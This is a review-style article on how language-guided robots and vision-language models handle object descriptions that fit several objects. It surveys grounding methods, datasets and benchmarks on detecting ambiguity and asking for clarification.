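# Ambiguous object descriptions in language-guided robots and how often models choose without asking

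## How a robot finds the object an instruction describes

A language-guided robot takes instructions in ordinary words and matches them to the things its camera shows. This matching step, which researchers call *grounding*, links a phrase to an object or to a region of an image. When the words fit several objects, the robot can ask which one the speaker means or pick one without asking. If it doesn't ask, the speaker may learn of the choice only from what the robot does next.

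A robot is told to "drive to the vehicle by the wall". Its camera shows a white van and a grey van against a wall, and a truck out in the open. The speaker means the grey van, which is the *referent*. "The vehicle by the wall" is a *referring expression*, a phrase used to pick out an object. It rules out the truck but fits both vans, so the *candidate set*, meaning all the objects in the scene that fit the description, has two members. The instruction is *underspecified* because its wording alone does not settle which object the speaker means. A better camera or detector would not resolve the ambiguity, since both vans are by the wall.

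### Ambiguity as a count of candidates

Computational linguists studied the speaker's side of this problem long before robots could see well. In *Computational Interpretations of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions*, Dale and Reiter (1994) asked how a program should word a reference so that a person can follow it. They required a *distinguishing description*, in which every property is true of the referent and every other object the hearer is attending to lacks at least one of those properties. If the referent is a small black dog, and a large white dog and a small black cat are also in view, "the black dog" works because "black" rules out the white dog and "dog" rules out the cat. If a grey van and a white van are both parked by a wall, "the vehicle by the wall" is accurate for the grey van but fits the white one equally well. Dale and Reiter add that the hearer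 must be able to perceive the difference easily, so "the magenta plug" is little use to someone who cannot tell magenta from maroon.

For the listener's side, Cecchinato, Inadumi and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Resolving*, give a formula. Write *I* for the image, *u* for the instruction and B(*I*) for the set of boxes around objects in the image. Let φ(*u*, *I*, *b*) equal 1 if the object in box *b* satisfies the instruction, and 0 if it does not. The candidate set is then

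R(*u*, *I*) = { *b* ∈ B(*I*) : φ(*u*, *I*, *b*) = 1 }

The instruction is ambiguous when R has more than one member and unambiguous when it has exactly one. If R is empty, the speaker has described something that is not there, which is a different fault. Under this definition, ambiguity depends on both the words and the scene, so the same sentence becomes unambiguous if the white van drives away. Ambiguity does not depend on what the speaker has in mind or whether the robot guesses correctly.

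### Highest-score grounding

The standard grounding model never computes that set. It ranks the objects and returns the winner. Mao, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Generation and Comprehension of Unambiguous Object Descriptions*, set out an early version of the procedure:

1. A detector proposes regions of the image that probably contain an object, and drops the weak proposals.
2. For each remaining region *R*, the model computes *p*(*S* | *R*, *I*), the probability that someone describing that region would produce the phrase *S*.
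3. Dividing each value by the sum of them all gives the probability that each region is the referent, on the assumption that all regions were equally likely beforehand.
4. The model returns the region with the highest probability.

Suppose the model scores the white van 0.49, the grey van 0.47 and the truck 0.04. It returns a single box around the white van with no comment, just as it would if the scores were 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Step 4 keeps the highest-scoring region and discards the margin, which was the only sign that the grey van was a close second. Even an exact tie produces one box, usually around whichever region came first in the list.

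Later models replaced the earlier components but often still chose the highest-scoring object. *Grounding DINO* (2023) presents a detector that can return many boxes for one text prompt, but for referring expressions it outputs only the object with the highest score. Ma, Yan and Wu (2026), in *Where Does Proposal Selection Fail?*, divide current systems into two families. Some still choose among a detector's proposals, while others use a *vision-language model*, which takes images and text and produces text, to write a box's coordinates as numbers. The second kind doesn't list alternative boxes, and models that turn an instruction directly into arm movement need not output a box at all.

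When a system keeps the scores it gives candidate objects, a low winning score is a sign that its choice may be wrong. Zakrzewski, Shpir and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement versus Softmax under Spatial Disambiguation*, used 9,508 descriptions to test a model that picks objects in 3D scans of rooms. When the target was the only object of its class in the room, the winning score averaged 0.771 and the model chose correctly 83.7% of the time. With two or more objects of that class, the average score fell to 0.480 and accuracy to 37.7%. In 45.6% of these cases, the model chose the wrong object of the right class.

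Those descriptions contain spatial details that should single out one object ("the chair by the window"), so the result shows confusion in the model more than true ambiguity. The model still returned an object every time. If it had answered only when its top score was above about 0.82, it would have answered 18.4% of the harder cases, and 29.4% of those answers would still have been wrong. Close scores suggest that several objects match the description, but the scores can't prove whether there is one match or several.

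Abrini and Chetouani (2026), in *CLUE*, found a similar trace in a vision-language model's attention, the internal weighting that links words to parts of the image. In a picture of two apples, the attention peaks on both for "the apple" but concentrates on one for "the red apple".

### RefCOCO and the single right answer

Grounding models give a single answer partly because of the data used to train and compare them. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have used RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg, which are collections of photographs with phrases describing objects in them. *Modeling Context in Referring Expressions* (Yu, Poirson and colleagues, 2016) describes the two-player game used to collect the phrases in RefCOCO and RefCOCO+. One player saw a photograph with a target object marked and typed a phrase describing it. The other saw only the photograph and the phrase, and had to click the right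 object for the pair to score.

The photographs contain an average of 3.9 objects of the same type, but the players had good reason to write phrases that tell them apart. Yu and colleagues give the example of a picture of three giraffes, where "the spotted giraffe" could mean any of them but "the giraffe with lowered head" identifies one.

For RefCOCOg, Mao and colleagues had a second worker read each description and click on the object. If the worker missed it, the researchers discarded the description and collected another. A few ambiguous descriptions presumably remained because the worker guessed correctly, but the filter removed many of the examples from which a model could have learned that one phrase may fit two objects.

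Training on such data favors models that commit to one object. The main training loss in Mao and colleagues' work is −log *p*(*R* | *S*, *I*), where *R* is the region the annotator meant. The loss is 0.69 for a model that splits its probability evenly between two vans and 0.01 for one that puts 0.99 on the right van. Every other region counts as wrong, including one that fits the words equally well. The usual test also compares the model's answer with a single annotated box. A predicted box is correct if the area it shares with the annotated box is at least half of the area the two cover together, and a model gets no credit for asking a question.

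Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit (2025), in their survey *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models*, write that one object per sentence is a strong assumption that often fails in real settings. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *GREx* that their model, after training on RefCOCO, marks only one of two men when the phrase plainly covers both. Their larger dataset, gRefCOCO, relaxes the assumption by including 90,064 phrases for several objects at once and 34,537 that match nothing in the picture. It still does not cover the case of the two vans, because a speaker who says "the vehicle by the wall" instead of "both vans" means only one of them, even though the description fits both.

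### Robots that asked

In *Interactively Picking Real-World Objects with Unconstrained Spoken Language Instructions*, Hatori, Kikuchi and colleagues (2017) had an industrial arm pick household goods out of cluttered boxes. Their model scored every object against the instruction. If other objects scored within a set margin of the best one, the system highlighted all of them on a screen and asked for more detail. The margin had to be set carefully, because the robot would keep asking for confirmation if it was too wide and act on guesses if it was too narrow.

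In simulation, the check flagged 21% of instructions. The top-scoring object was correct for 94.9% of the instructions that passed and 63.6% of those flagged, so the margin identified the riskier instructions. Adding information for the flagged instructions raised overall accuracy from 88.0% to 92.7%, although the "reply" in this test was another description of the same object from the dataset.

*Interactive Visual Grounding of Referring Expressions for Human-Robot Interaction* (Shridhar and Hsu, 2018) presents INGRESS, a system that came closer to using an explicit set of candidates. A neural network generates a description of each image region, and the system compares these descriptions with the user's words. A clustering step then sorts the regions into relevant and irrelevant ones. If several relevant objects remain, another network evaluates the spatial relations between pairs of objects,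 and the clustering runs again. If there is still more than one candidate, the robot points its arm at one and asks, for example, "Do you mean this red cup?" The user can answer yes or no, or give a correction such as "no, the red cup on the right".

In a study with 16 people, INGRESS needed 1.16 questions on average, while a simpler robot that pointed at objects in turn and asked "do you mean this object?" needed 1.91. These figures measure how good the questions were, but not how often INGRESS would overlook an ambiguity or ask unnecessarily, because the experimenter gave an ambiguous instruction in every trial. Abrini and Chetouani see a related weakness in newer systems that learn from recorded conversations, which will always ask a question if every conversation in their training data contains one.

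A robot facing the two vans can respond in several ways. It can ask which one the user means ("the white van or the grey one?"), list both and wait, or refuse to act. Each of these responses *flags* the ambiguity, because the user learns that more than one object fits. The robot can also just drive to one of the vans. This is *silent selection*, which means acting on one candidate without telling the user that others also fit. Picking a van and mentioning a distinguishing detail ("driving to the white van") falls between flagging and silent selection. An attentive user who meant the grey van will hear "white" and object, but a user who has not noticed the second van may let it pass.

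*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether robot agents hold back when they should, counts 964 cases in which a model picks one of the possible objects without asking, an error it labels "arbitrary target." In one example, the model moves the wooden block on the right, though the instruction did not specify which block.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, give the robot the option of looking again. They set up five tabletop scenes in which the first camera view did not show enough to choose reliably. A robot that chose immediately from that view was right in two of the five. Moving the camera can reveal a label that faces away, but not which of two fully visible vans the speaker wants.

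### Duplicates, vague words and viewpoints

The simplest source of ambiguity is duplicate objects, such as two vans by the wall, or two mugs when someone says "pass me the mug". Objects of different types can also be ambiguous if they share the attribute named in the instruction, as when someone says "pass me the white object" in a kitchen with a white cup and a white plate. Cecchinato and colleagues put such shared attributes in a separate category. In all these cases, each object clearly fits the words or clearly does not, so the robot only has to count the matching objects to detect the ambiguity.

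When an instruction uses a vague attribute, the number of objects that match it is uncertain. A user in Hatori and colleagues' tests asked for the "black box", meaning one that was black all over, and the system chose a box that was black and orange. Another user wrote "thin" for the upright one of two identical boxes. Whether a black and orange box is "black" has no fixed answer, so the first instruction matches one box or two depending on how strictly one reads the word. Two careful annotators could disagree about whether such an instruction is ambiguous, and that disagreement would affect any error rate based on their labels.

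The meaning of a spatial term can also depend on viewpoint. Shridhar and Hsu separate phrases that take an object as the reference point ("next to the teddy bear") from those that take the user ("on my left") or the robot ("on your right"). If a user facing the robot across a table says only "the bottle on the left", the phrase can match one bottle from the user's viewpoint and a different one from the robot's. A system that counts candidates only from its own camera finds one match and does not ask for clarification. INGRESS looked for words such as "my" and "your" and recalculated positions from the matching viewpoint, but "the bottle on the left" contains no such word. Shridhar and Hsu describe the keyword method as a limited solution for simple cases.

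### Detection rate and false alarm rate

If a test has 10 ambiguous instructions and 10 clear ones, a model might flag 6 of the ambiguous ones and 1 of the clear ones as ambiguous. Its *detection rate*, the share of ambiguous instructions it recognises as ambiguous, is then 60%. (Many papers call this recall.) Its *false alarm rate*, the share of clear instructions it wrongly calls ambiguous, is 10%. The model may still choose correctly on the four ambiguous instructions it missed, since it can pick the right one of two vans without asking.

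Neither the detection rate nor the false alarm rate means much alone. Abrini and Chetouani tested Gemma 3 4B, a small vision-language model from Google, on real photographs, with equal numbers of clear and ambiguous instructions. The model labeled every instruction ambiguous, so both rates were 100%. A robot using it would ask for clarification even when told to pick up the mug from a table with only one mug on it.

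Some studies report *precision*, the share of flagged instructions that really are ambiguous, instead of the false alarm rate. In the imagined test, precision is 6 out of 7, or 86%. Precision depends on the mix of instructions. If the same model receives 10 ambiguous instructions and 90 clear ones, it raises 6 correct flags and 9 false ones, so precision drops to 40% even though the false alarm rate is still 10%.

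Abrini and Chetouani also built a detector that uses the attention peaks to flag ambiguous instructions. On the same photographs, it caught 87.4% of the ambiguous instructions (its detection rate), and 68.0% of the instructions it flagged were ambiguous (its precision). When half the instructions in a test are ambiguous, the false alarm rate equals the detection rate × (1 − precision) / precision, so the detector wrongly flagged about 41% of the clear instructions.

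## People and models answering questions about one of several similar objects

To measure a detection rate, researchers often ask a model whether an instruction is ambiguous. Someone who tells a robot to "drive to the vehicle by the wall" gives no such hint, so the model has to point out the ambiguity unprompted. Visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about a picture, offers a simple way to test this. "What color is the bus?" is ambiguous in a street with three buses because, as with the driving instruction, more than one object fits the description.

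### Explicit, implicit and high-risk answers

Testoni, Plank and Fernández (2024), in *RACQUET*, paired 373 everyday photographs with 500 questions about one of several similar objects. One author wrote the questions and the others checked them. They tried to leave out scenes with an obvious best guess, so the largest candidate object could be at most 50% bigger than the next largest. They also left out scenes with more than ten candidates and questions whose answer would be the same for every candidate.

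Such questions have no single right answer, so the researchers sorted the replies by how they dealt with the ambiguity. For a picture of a blue bus between two red ones, the classes are:

- **Explicit:** the reply asks which bus the user means, or gives the color of more than one.
- **Implicit:** the reply covers one bus but identifies it ("The bus in the middle is blue"), so the user has a chance to object.
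- **High risk:** the reply is just "The bus is red".

An explicit reply points out the ambiguity, an implicit reply is like the robot that announces "driving to the white van", and a high-risk reply silently selects one object. A language model sorted the replies from their text alone, and its labels agreed closely with human annotators' labels on a sample of 50 replies.

Four volunteers each answered 25 of the ambiguous questions and 25 clear questions about the same pictures. Of their 100 replies to the ambiguous questions, 91 were explicit. About half of those asked for clarification, and about half described several objects. On the clear questions, every volunteer just described the object. The sample is small, and the instructions reminded the volunteers that the conversation might continue, which may have encouraged them to ask, while the models got only the picture and the question.

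No model came close to the human rate. OpenAI's GPT-4o had the highest share of explicit replies, at 43.3%. LLaVA and Qwen-VL-Chat, two openly available models, gave high-risk replies more than 79% of the time. Another open model, Molmo 7B-D, gave the fewest (17.1%), partly because it often identified the one object it was describing. The models' explicit replies all described several objects, and none asked the user which one was meant.

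### Candidates that appear in the reasoning but not in the answer

A model might give a single answer because it failed to detect the other buses. To check, Testoni and colleagues prompted three of the models to reason step by step before answering, and judged the steps and the final answer separately. In 69% of GPT-4o's responses, at least one step mentioned several possible referents. Yet no model explicitly flagged the ambiguity in more than 16.1% of its final answers. GPT-4o therefore flagged ambiguity less often in its final answers than it had without the step-by-step reasoning.

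In one example, the question was about the color of "the airplane's tail" in a picture of three airplanes. GPT-4o counted the airplanes, listed one blue tail and two red ones, and noted that the question did not specify which airplane. It then chose the airplane in the center as the most prominent and answered "red". Without the reasoning step, it had answered "blue".

In cases like this, the model finds several candidates, but its final answer doesn't mention that there was more than one. The prompt may be part of the cause, since asking for "the final answer" suggests a single answer. A person reading the whole response would learn that there were three airplanes, but a robot controller that used only the last line would not receive that information.

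A milder prompt did better for some models. With "Let me know if you need further information to answer the question" added, GPT-4o gave explicit replies more often and LLaVA somewhat more often, but Molmo gave them less often. The added sentence did not lead to needless questions or lists in a test on 50 clear questions.

### Which object the models choose

When the models answered about a single object, they usually chose the largest candidate or the one nearest the center of the picture. Testoni and colleagues matched each of these replies to the object it described and found that GPT-4o chose such an object 77.5% of the time, compared with 44.5% for random choice. The rates for LLaVA-34B and Molmo 7B-D were 76.1% and 76.6%, compared with 51.5% and 49.5% for random choice. A robot that chose this way would tend to pick whichever van looked bigger in its camera, which is often just the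 closer one.

Prominence is sometimes a fair clue to which object a speaker means. In *AQUA*, a set of questions graded by ambiguity, Jang and Kim (2026) treat a direct answer as correct when one object dominates the picture, such as a hot dog when someone asks "What toppings are on this?" In 48 of 50 such cases, most human annotators agreed. In RACQUET, though, the objects differed so little in size and position that people still asked for clarification or described several of them.

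Removing those differences seemed to help. Testoni and colleagues took 20 photographs of a man and a woman of similar size, cropped them where necessary so that both people stood equally far from the center, and asked "What is the person wearing?" GPT-4o gave an explicit reply every time and Molmo did in all but two cases, while LLaVA mostly gave high-risk replies. The wording probably explains some of this improvement. In the main set, GPT-4o and Molmo already gave mostly explicit replies when the question said "the person", but about half as many when it said "the woman" or "the kid".

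A smaller set of 240 questions tested social stereotypes with generated pictures of two people who differed in gender, ethnicity or disability. One question was "What is the assertive person wearing?", although nothing in the picture shows who is assertive. When the question said only "the person", GPT-4o and Molmo gave explicit replies for all but one of these pictures. They did so far less often when the adjective was added, and the models usually described the person who fit the stereotype. An added word can therefore stop a model from flagging an ambiguity that the word doesn't resolve.

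### Newer models

The models tested in RACQUET date from 2024 or earlier, and later models have not reliably done better. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is not Enough*, tested five models on 457 ambiguous questions and 330 clear ones about everyday photographs. The table shows how often each model committed to a single answer on the ambiguous questions.

| Model | Default | Told to list the candidates first | Told to inspect, judge and then decide |
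|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.5% | 54.7% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 95.8% | 48.9% | 8.5% |
| GLM-4.6V | 99.0% | 62.0% | 12.0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 100% | 85.0% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.0% | 10.0% | 11.0% |

Listing the candidates first was enough for Gemini, but Mistral's model still gave a single answer 85% of the time. The last column combines marks on the objects in the picture with a fixed procedure in which the model inspects the candidates, judges whether only one fits, and decides how to reply. With the marks alone, every model except Gemini still gave a single answer at least 90% of the time, so most of the gain came from the procedure. The procedure did not make the models overcautious, since all five handled at least 99% of the clear questions correctly.

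The paper's abstract reports the rate above 95% for models that had already listed the candidates, but in the results that rate is for the default condition. The rates after listing range from 10% to 85%. The measure also combines implicit and high-risk replies, so it is an upper limit on silent selection.

Jang and Kim found much the same with GPT-5. They used 900 questions with two or three plausible referents, where the model should list the options, and 900 about crowded scenes, where it should ask for clarification. GPT-5 listed the options in 0.33% of the first group and asked in 0.78% of the second. This scoring is strict, because a model that lists options when it should have asked gets no credit. In a sample of 50 questions from each group, the majority of annotators preferred the expected response in only 32. Most of the models' errors, however, were confident single answers.

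### Asking a model outright

In *Acknowledging Focus Ambiguity in Visual Questions*, presented at the ICCV computer vision conference in 2025, Chen, Tseng and colleagues tested whether models could recognize ambiguous questions. They collected 5,500 visual questions, 2,437 of them ambiguous, gave each model a definition of ambiguity, and told it to answer "ambiguous" or "unambiguous". GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning did best, with 69.6% correct. Always answering "unambiguous" would score about 56%.

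GPT-4o called 53.3% of the questions ambiguous. Together with its accuracy, this implies that it correctly flagged roughly three quarters of the ambiguous questions and wrongly flagged about a third of the clear ones. So GPT-4o can detect more ambiguity than it mentions unprompted, although the two studies used different questions.

Other models gave one answer much more often than the other. With the basic prompt, Molmo 7B classified 99.5% of the questions as ambiguous, and InternVL2, a much larger model, classified 28.5% as ambiguous. Neither did better than always answering "unambiguous". The fact that Molmo gave few high-risk replies in RACQUET therefore doesn't show that it can tell ambiguous questions from clear ones.

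Finding all the candidates was even harder. Half of the ambiguous questions could refer to three or more objects, and one of the systems, GLaMM, consistently marked only one region.

### Getting models to ask only when they should

Another approach is to tell the model to ask if it is unsure. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a test called ClearVQA by having a language model remove or blur details in clear questions. The test covers misspellings and unclear intentions as well as unclear referents. They mixed these questions with an equal number of clear ones and told the models to answer unless a question seemed ambiguous, in which case they should ask for clarification. GPT-4o asked for clarification on 44.5% of the ambiguous questions. Of all its requests for clarification, 70.6% were for ambiguous questions, which implies that it also asked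 on about 19% of the clear ones. The older GPT-4V asked on 33.2% of the ambiguous questions and about 5% of the clear ones.

Training helped more than prompting. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on examples of when to ask reached a detection rate of 54.1% and a precision of 93.9%, with a false alarm rate of about 4%. Its accuracy score on the ambiguous questions was 37.9 when it could ask and 31.6 when it had to answer at once. GPT-4 played the user in these tests and could reply only "yes" or "no".

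Jang and Kim also trained small models, with larger gains. After training, a model with 3 billion parameters listed the options in 82.2% of the cases that called for a list and asked a question in 86.3% of the cases that called for one. GPT-5 did so in only 10.7% and 4.8% of those cases, even with a prompt that explained the strategies. The same process generated the training and test questions, which favors the trained model, but it did about as well on 400 new questions about pictures from another collection.

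Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026), in *AMBISTEER*, changed how models respond without retraining them. They worked with three open models of about 8 billion parameters, which almost never asked for clarification by default. The method, called activation steering, has these steps:

1. Pair each question with two replies, one that flags the ambiguity and one that commits to a single object.
2. Record the model's internal activations (the numbers passed between its layers) for both replies, and average the differences over many pairs. This gives a vector *v*.
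3. While the model writes its answer, replace each activation *h* in the chosen layers with *h* + *αv*. A positive *α* pushes the model toward flagging and a negative *α* pushes it away.

Steering did little alone, but it strengthened the effect of a prompt. On the ClearVQA questions, one model asked for clarification 3% of the time with steering alone, 44% with a prompt alone and 92% with both. Averaged over the three models and two sets of questions, the combination flagged 86.4% of the ambiguous questions, but also 66.3% of the clear ones.

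The researchers then added a classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether a question is ambiguous and sets the sign of *α* accordingly. The detection rate fell to 73.6% and the false alarm rate to 17.0%. The share of questions handled appropriately rose from 59.0% to 77.0%. In a check of 50 ambiguous questions, each model gave between 9 and 16 replies that listed several candidates as intended but contained a factual error.

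Riedler and colleagues also report that one annotator reviewed 1,928 ClearVQA questions that were supposed to have unclear referents and judged only 51.6% of them ambiguous, 32.8% clear, and the rest uncertain or of poor quality. A model that directly answers a clear question mislabeled as ambiguous is right to do so, but the score counts the answer as a missed ambiguity. Jian and colleagues had volunteers filter their test set, so it is hard to tell how much this affects their published rates.

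### Answering and acting

These results may not apply to robots, because a wrong action can be harder to correct than a wrong answer. A user who is told the color of the wrong bus can say "no, the other one", but a robot that has emptied the wrong cup can't undo it. A model might therefore guess freely in conversation and still be careful before it moves something. These experiments can't rule that out, since a wrong guess had no consequences in any of them.

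However, a wrong answer is easy to correct only if the user notices it. Chen and colleagues imagine a blind person who asks "What is the cleaning product?" when several are in view, is told about the wrong one, and washes the dishes with window cleaner. A robot's mistake may be easier to catch if someone nearby sees the arm reach for the wrong mug.

A model asked the color of one of three buses can give all three colors in one sentence, and all the RACQUET models' explicit replies to the plain questions took this form. But a robot told to drive to one van can't comply by driving to both. It has to ask, or show the candidates and wait for a reply, and the RACQUET models did neither. GPT-4o's 43.3% is therefore a poor estimate of how often it would stop to check before acting.

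## Judging whether an instruction is ambiguous in a scanned room

A visual question comes with one photograph, but a robot can see a room from many positions, and a kettle may hide a second mug from its current view. To decide whether "the mug" is ambiguous, the robot has to consider the whole room. In *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection*, Ding, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this with Ambi3D, a set of 22,081 instructions for 703 rooms from ScanNet, a public collection of indoor 3D scans made from video. A model receives a scanned room and an instruction and has to say whether the instruction is ambiguous, without having to find the object or move anything.

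### Several chairs near the table, one chair by the window

The instructions came from three sources. GPT-4o turned 8,224 questions people had asked about the rooms into commands, for example changing "Is there a book on the nightstand?" into "Pick up the book that is on the nightstand". It also wrote 7,522 instructions that were meant to be ambiguous. To create ambiguity between duplicate objects, it had to name the type of object without giving a color, size or location, as in "Please pass me the cup".

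People wrote the other 6,335 as *hard negatives*, which look ambiguous but are not. One example is "the chair by the window" in a room where only one of several chairs is by the window. A model that flags every mention of a chair as ambiguous when the room has more than one will get this wrong.

Three trained annotators labeled each instruction independently, and the researchers kept it only if all three agreed on whether it was ambiguous. That left 11,601 ambiguous instructions and 10,480 clear ones. GPT-4o wrote only 7,522 instructions to be ambiguous, so at least 4,079 of the ambiguous ones came from the other two sources. This means at least 28% of the instructions not intended to be ambiguous were ambiguous. GPT-4o's rewording may have caused some of that ambiguity, and the agreement rule removed an unknown number of borderline cases, so the figure isn't a natural rate.

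Some labels are open to dispute even when annotators agree on them. Ambi3D counts "Please open the kitchen cabinets" as ambiguous because the room has several cabinets, but many people would open them all.

The closest parallel to "the vehicle by the wall" is "Move the chair near the table" in a room where several chairs are near the table. Both landmarks rule out some objects but leave more than one. The clear phrase "the chair by the window" has the same form, so the wording doesn't show which instruction is ambiguous. The model has to count the chairs near the landmark.

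Ding and colleagues classify "the chair near the table" as spatial ambiguity, along with viewpoint-dependent phrases such as "to the left of the table". Their separate category for duplicate objects covers general names such as "the cup". Neither category isolates the two-van case. *AmbiRefer3D*, a larger dataset of 47,085 samples for training systems to ask clarifying questions, also uses "the chair near the table" as its example of an unclear reference.

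### Models that lean towards "clear" or "ambiguous"

Ding and colleagues gave each model a definition of ambiguity and told it to answer 1 for ambiguous or 0 for clear. The table shows the results for duplicate objects and for clear instructions. The last column is the detection rate for duplicate objects minus the false alarm rate. A model that flagged instructions at random would score about 0, however many it flagged, and a perfect model would score 100.

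| Model | Duplicate-object cases detected | Clear instructions judged clear | Detection rate minus false alarm rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSceneLLM | 9.4% | 92.7% | 2 |
| Video-3D LLM | 12.9% | 89.7% | 3 |
| 3D-LLM | 13.6% | 88.9% | 2 |
| Chat-Scene | 18.9% | 81.1% | 0 |
| InternVL-3.5 | 21.0% | 94.4% | 15 |
| Qwen3-VL | 27.5% | 78.2% | 6 |
| AmbiVer | 53.6% | 67.7% | 21 |
| LLaVA-3D | 59.6% | 54.3% | 14 |
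| LLaVA-Video | 90.4% | 20.5% | 11 |

LLaVA-Video had by far the highest detection rate, but it also called 79.5% of the clear instructions ambiguous. The first four models called nearly everything clear. Chat-Scene flagged clear instructions as often as it flagged duplicate objects. All four were designed to work with 3D scenes, so access to the room's layout was not enough to detect ambiguity reliably.

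LLaVA-3D detected ambiguity much more often when the wording alone suggested it. It detected 95.6% of the instructions with subjective or relative adjectives ("the comfortable couch") and 91.0% of those with vague verbs ("adjust the pillow"). It detected 62.9% of the instructions with spatial ambiguity, which includes the example of the chairs near the table. The first four models listed in the table detected between 6% and 17% of these spatial cases.

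The scoring may exaggerate the lean towards "clear". If a model's reply contained no digit, a program searched the reply for key words, checking for "clear" and "specific" before "vague" or "ambiguous". A reply such as "the instruction is not specific enough" would therefore count as "clear", and so would a reply with none of the key words. AmbiVer gave its verdict in a fixed format, so it avoided this step.

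The general-purpose models in the table are also small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so their scores don't show how well the largest current models would do on the same instructions.

### Merging views to count objects

AmbiVer is the researchers' own system. Its final judge is an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, but other components first collect the evidence:

1. A language parser splits the instruction into parts. "Move the chair near the table" has an action (move), a target (chair) and a relation (near the table).
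2. The system reconstructs the room from the video and draws a map of it from above.
3. It selects about 100 video frames, skipping those in which the camera has barely moved or turned.
4. The Grounding DINO detector searches each frame for the target, in this case "chair", and draws boxes around what it finds.
5. The system projects a ray from the camera through each box into the room. It links two detections from different frames if their rays pass within 30 cm of each other, their directions differ by no more than 60°, and the smaller box has more than a fifth of the larger one's area. All the detections connected by such links count as one chair.
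6. It ranks the resulting chairs by the detector's confidence, keeps up to six and picks one good picture of each.
7. Qwen3-VL receives the instruction, the map and the pictures. It decides whether the instruction is ambiguous and can suggest a question to ask the user.

The process takes about 7.5 seconds per instruction on a single graphics card, which Ding and colleagues consider acceptable for a robot that pauses before it moves.

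Step 5 is needed because a camera that passes one chair may record it in a dozen frames, so twelve detections could mean anywhere from one to twelve chairs. The map also helps. *Imaginative Perception Tokens Enhance Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) describes how a view from above removes duplicate sightings by giving each object a single location.

The researchers measured the value of each component by removing it. In the first version of their paper, the full system judged 81.3% of all instructions correctly. Accuracy fell to 58.6% without merging, 62.1% without the parser and 65.0% when the frames were spaced evenly in time. Choosing each picture by the detector's confidence alone, ignoring how visible the object was, lowered accuracy only slightly, to 79.9%.

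The published accuracy and F1 score, a measure that combines precision and detection rate, imply that without merging, the detection rate fell from 79% to about 25% and the false alarm rate from 16% to about 4%. The drop in false alarms is surprising, because without merging one chair could look like several. Both rates probably fell because the system passed the six most confident detections directly to the judge. All six could show the same chair from different angles, in which case the judge would have received no image of a second one.

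Removing the map had the reverse effect. By the same calculation, the system flagged about 98% of the ambiguous instructions and 89% of the clear ones. The judge still had pictures of the chairs, but without the map it could not determine that only one was by the window.

These tests show which components matter, but they probably overstate how well AmbiVer works. The first version of the paper reported that AmbiVer detected 80.1% of duplicate-object cases and judged 83.6% of clear instructions correctly. An April 2026 revision lowered those figures to the 53.6% and 67.7% in the table. On the revised figures, AmbiVer catches about twice as many duplicate-object cases as Qwen3-VL alone, but it also wrongly flags more clear instructions as ambiguous (32.3% compared with 21.8%).

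Merging can introduce errors. If two chairs stand side by side, a ray towards one can pass within 30 cm of a ray towards the other. A single mistaken link then joins every sighting of both chairs, so the judge receives one chair instead of two. The system also can't recover an object that the detector missed in every frame. Ding and colleagues found that AmbiVer still misses some duplicates, such as several cups when the instruction is "bring me the cup", and sometimes flags clear instructions as ambiguous, such as "turn on the smallest monitor".

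Larger models don't reliably combine views of a scene by themselves. *OneScene-Bench* (Suhas, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models by showing them two photographs of the same scene and asking how many different objects of one type the photographs contained in total. When both photographs showed the same objects, accuracy ranged from 45.5% to 81.5%. When each photograph showed at least one object missing from the other, accuracy ranged from 4.5% to 50.0%. GPT-5.5 dropped from 70.0% to 38.5%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash from 81.5% to 50.0%.

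The four models that Suhas and colleagues examined more closely often gave the larger of their two single-photograph counts as the total. If one photograph shows only the white van and the other only the grey van, this shortcut gives a total of one van, and "the vehicle by the wall" seems unambiguous. But recognizing ambiguity is easier than counting exactly, because a model that counts three chairs when there are four still counts more than one.

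The difficulty extends beyond rooms and pairs of photographs. *CrossView* (2026) tested models on counting across several cameras in surveillance and driving footage. They scored between 25% and 47%, and using larger models did not solve the problem.

### Training models to recognize ambiguity

Ding and colleagues also trained the five 3D models on Ambi3D instructions from 649 rooms and tested them on 2,131 instructions from the other 54. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. Before training, LLaVA-3D scored 63.6% and the others scored about 50%, the level expected from guessing. Afterwards, all five scored between 77% and 81%.

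In the first version of the paper, AmbiVer beat them with 83.3% accuracy and no training. The revised figures make that ranking doubtful, because they would limit AmbiVer's accuracy on the full dataset to about 73% even if it caught every ambiguity other than duplicate objects.

Some of the gain from training may come from clues in the wording. GPT-4o had to name duplicate objects without a distinguishing detail, whereas the hard negatives always included one. A trained model could learn that short, general descriptions are often ambiguous, and label them that way without checking the room. The researchers controlled for instruction length, but the wording could still contain other clues.

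The yes-or-no prompt also suggests to the model that the instruction might be ambiguous. *Do 3D Large Language Models Really Use 3D Evidence?* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed this hint by asking six 3D models ordinary questions about ScanNet rooms and letting them answer freely. For example, the models were asked where the window was in a room with two windows. For a reply to pass, the model had to recognize that several objects fit, either ask which one the user meant or list them, and avoid any false or unsupported statement about the room.

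When questions gave only the type of object, the models passed between 0% and 9.2% of them. When questions added a detail that still fit several objects, such as "large" in a bathroom with two large stalls, the models passed between 0% and 20.4%. Chat-Scene passed 9.2% of the questions that gave only the type, about half its detection rate for duplicate objects in Ambi3D. 3D-LLM passed 0.5%, compared with a detection rate of 13.6% in Ambi3D. The questions differ from Ambi3D's, and the scoring is stricter, since a model that asks "which window?" but miscounts the windows fails. Even so, as in visual question answering, the models flagged ambiguity less often when they weren't prompted to look for it.

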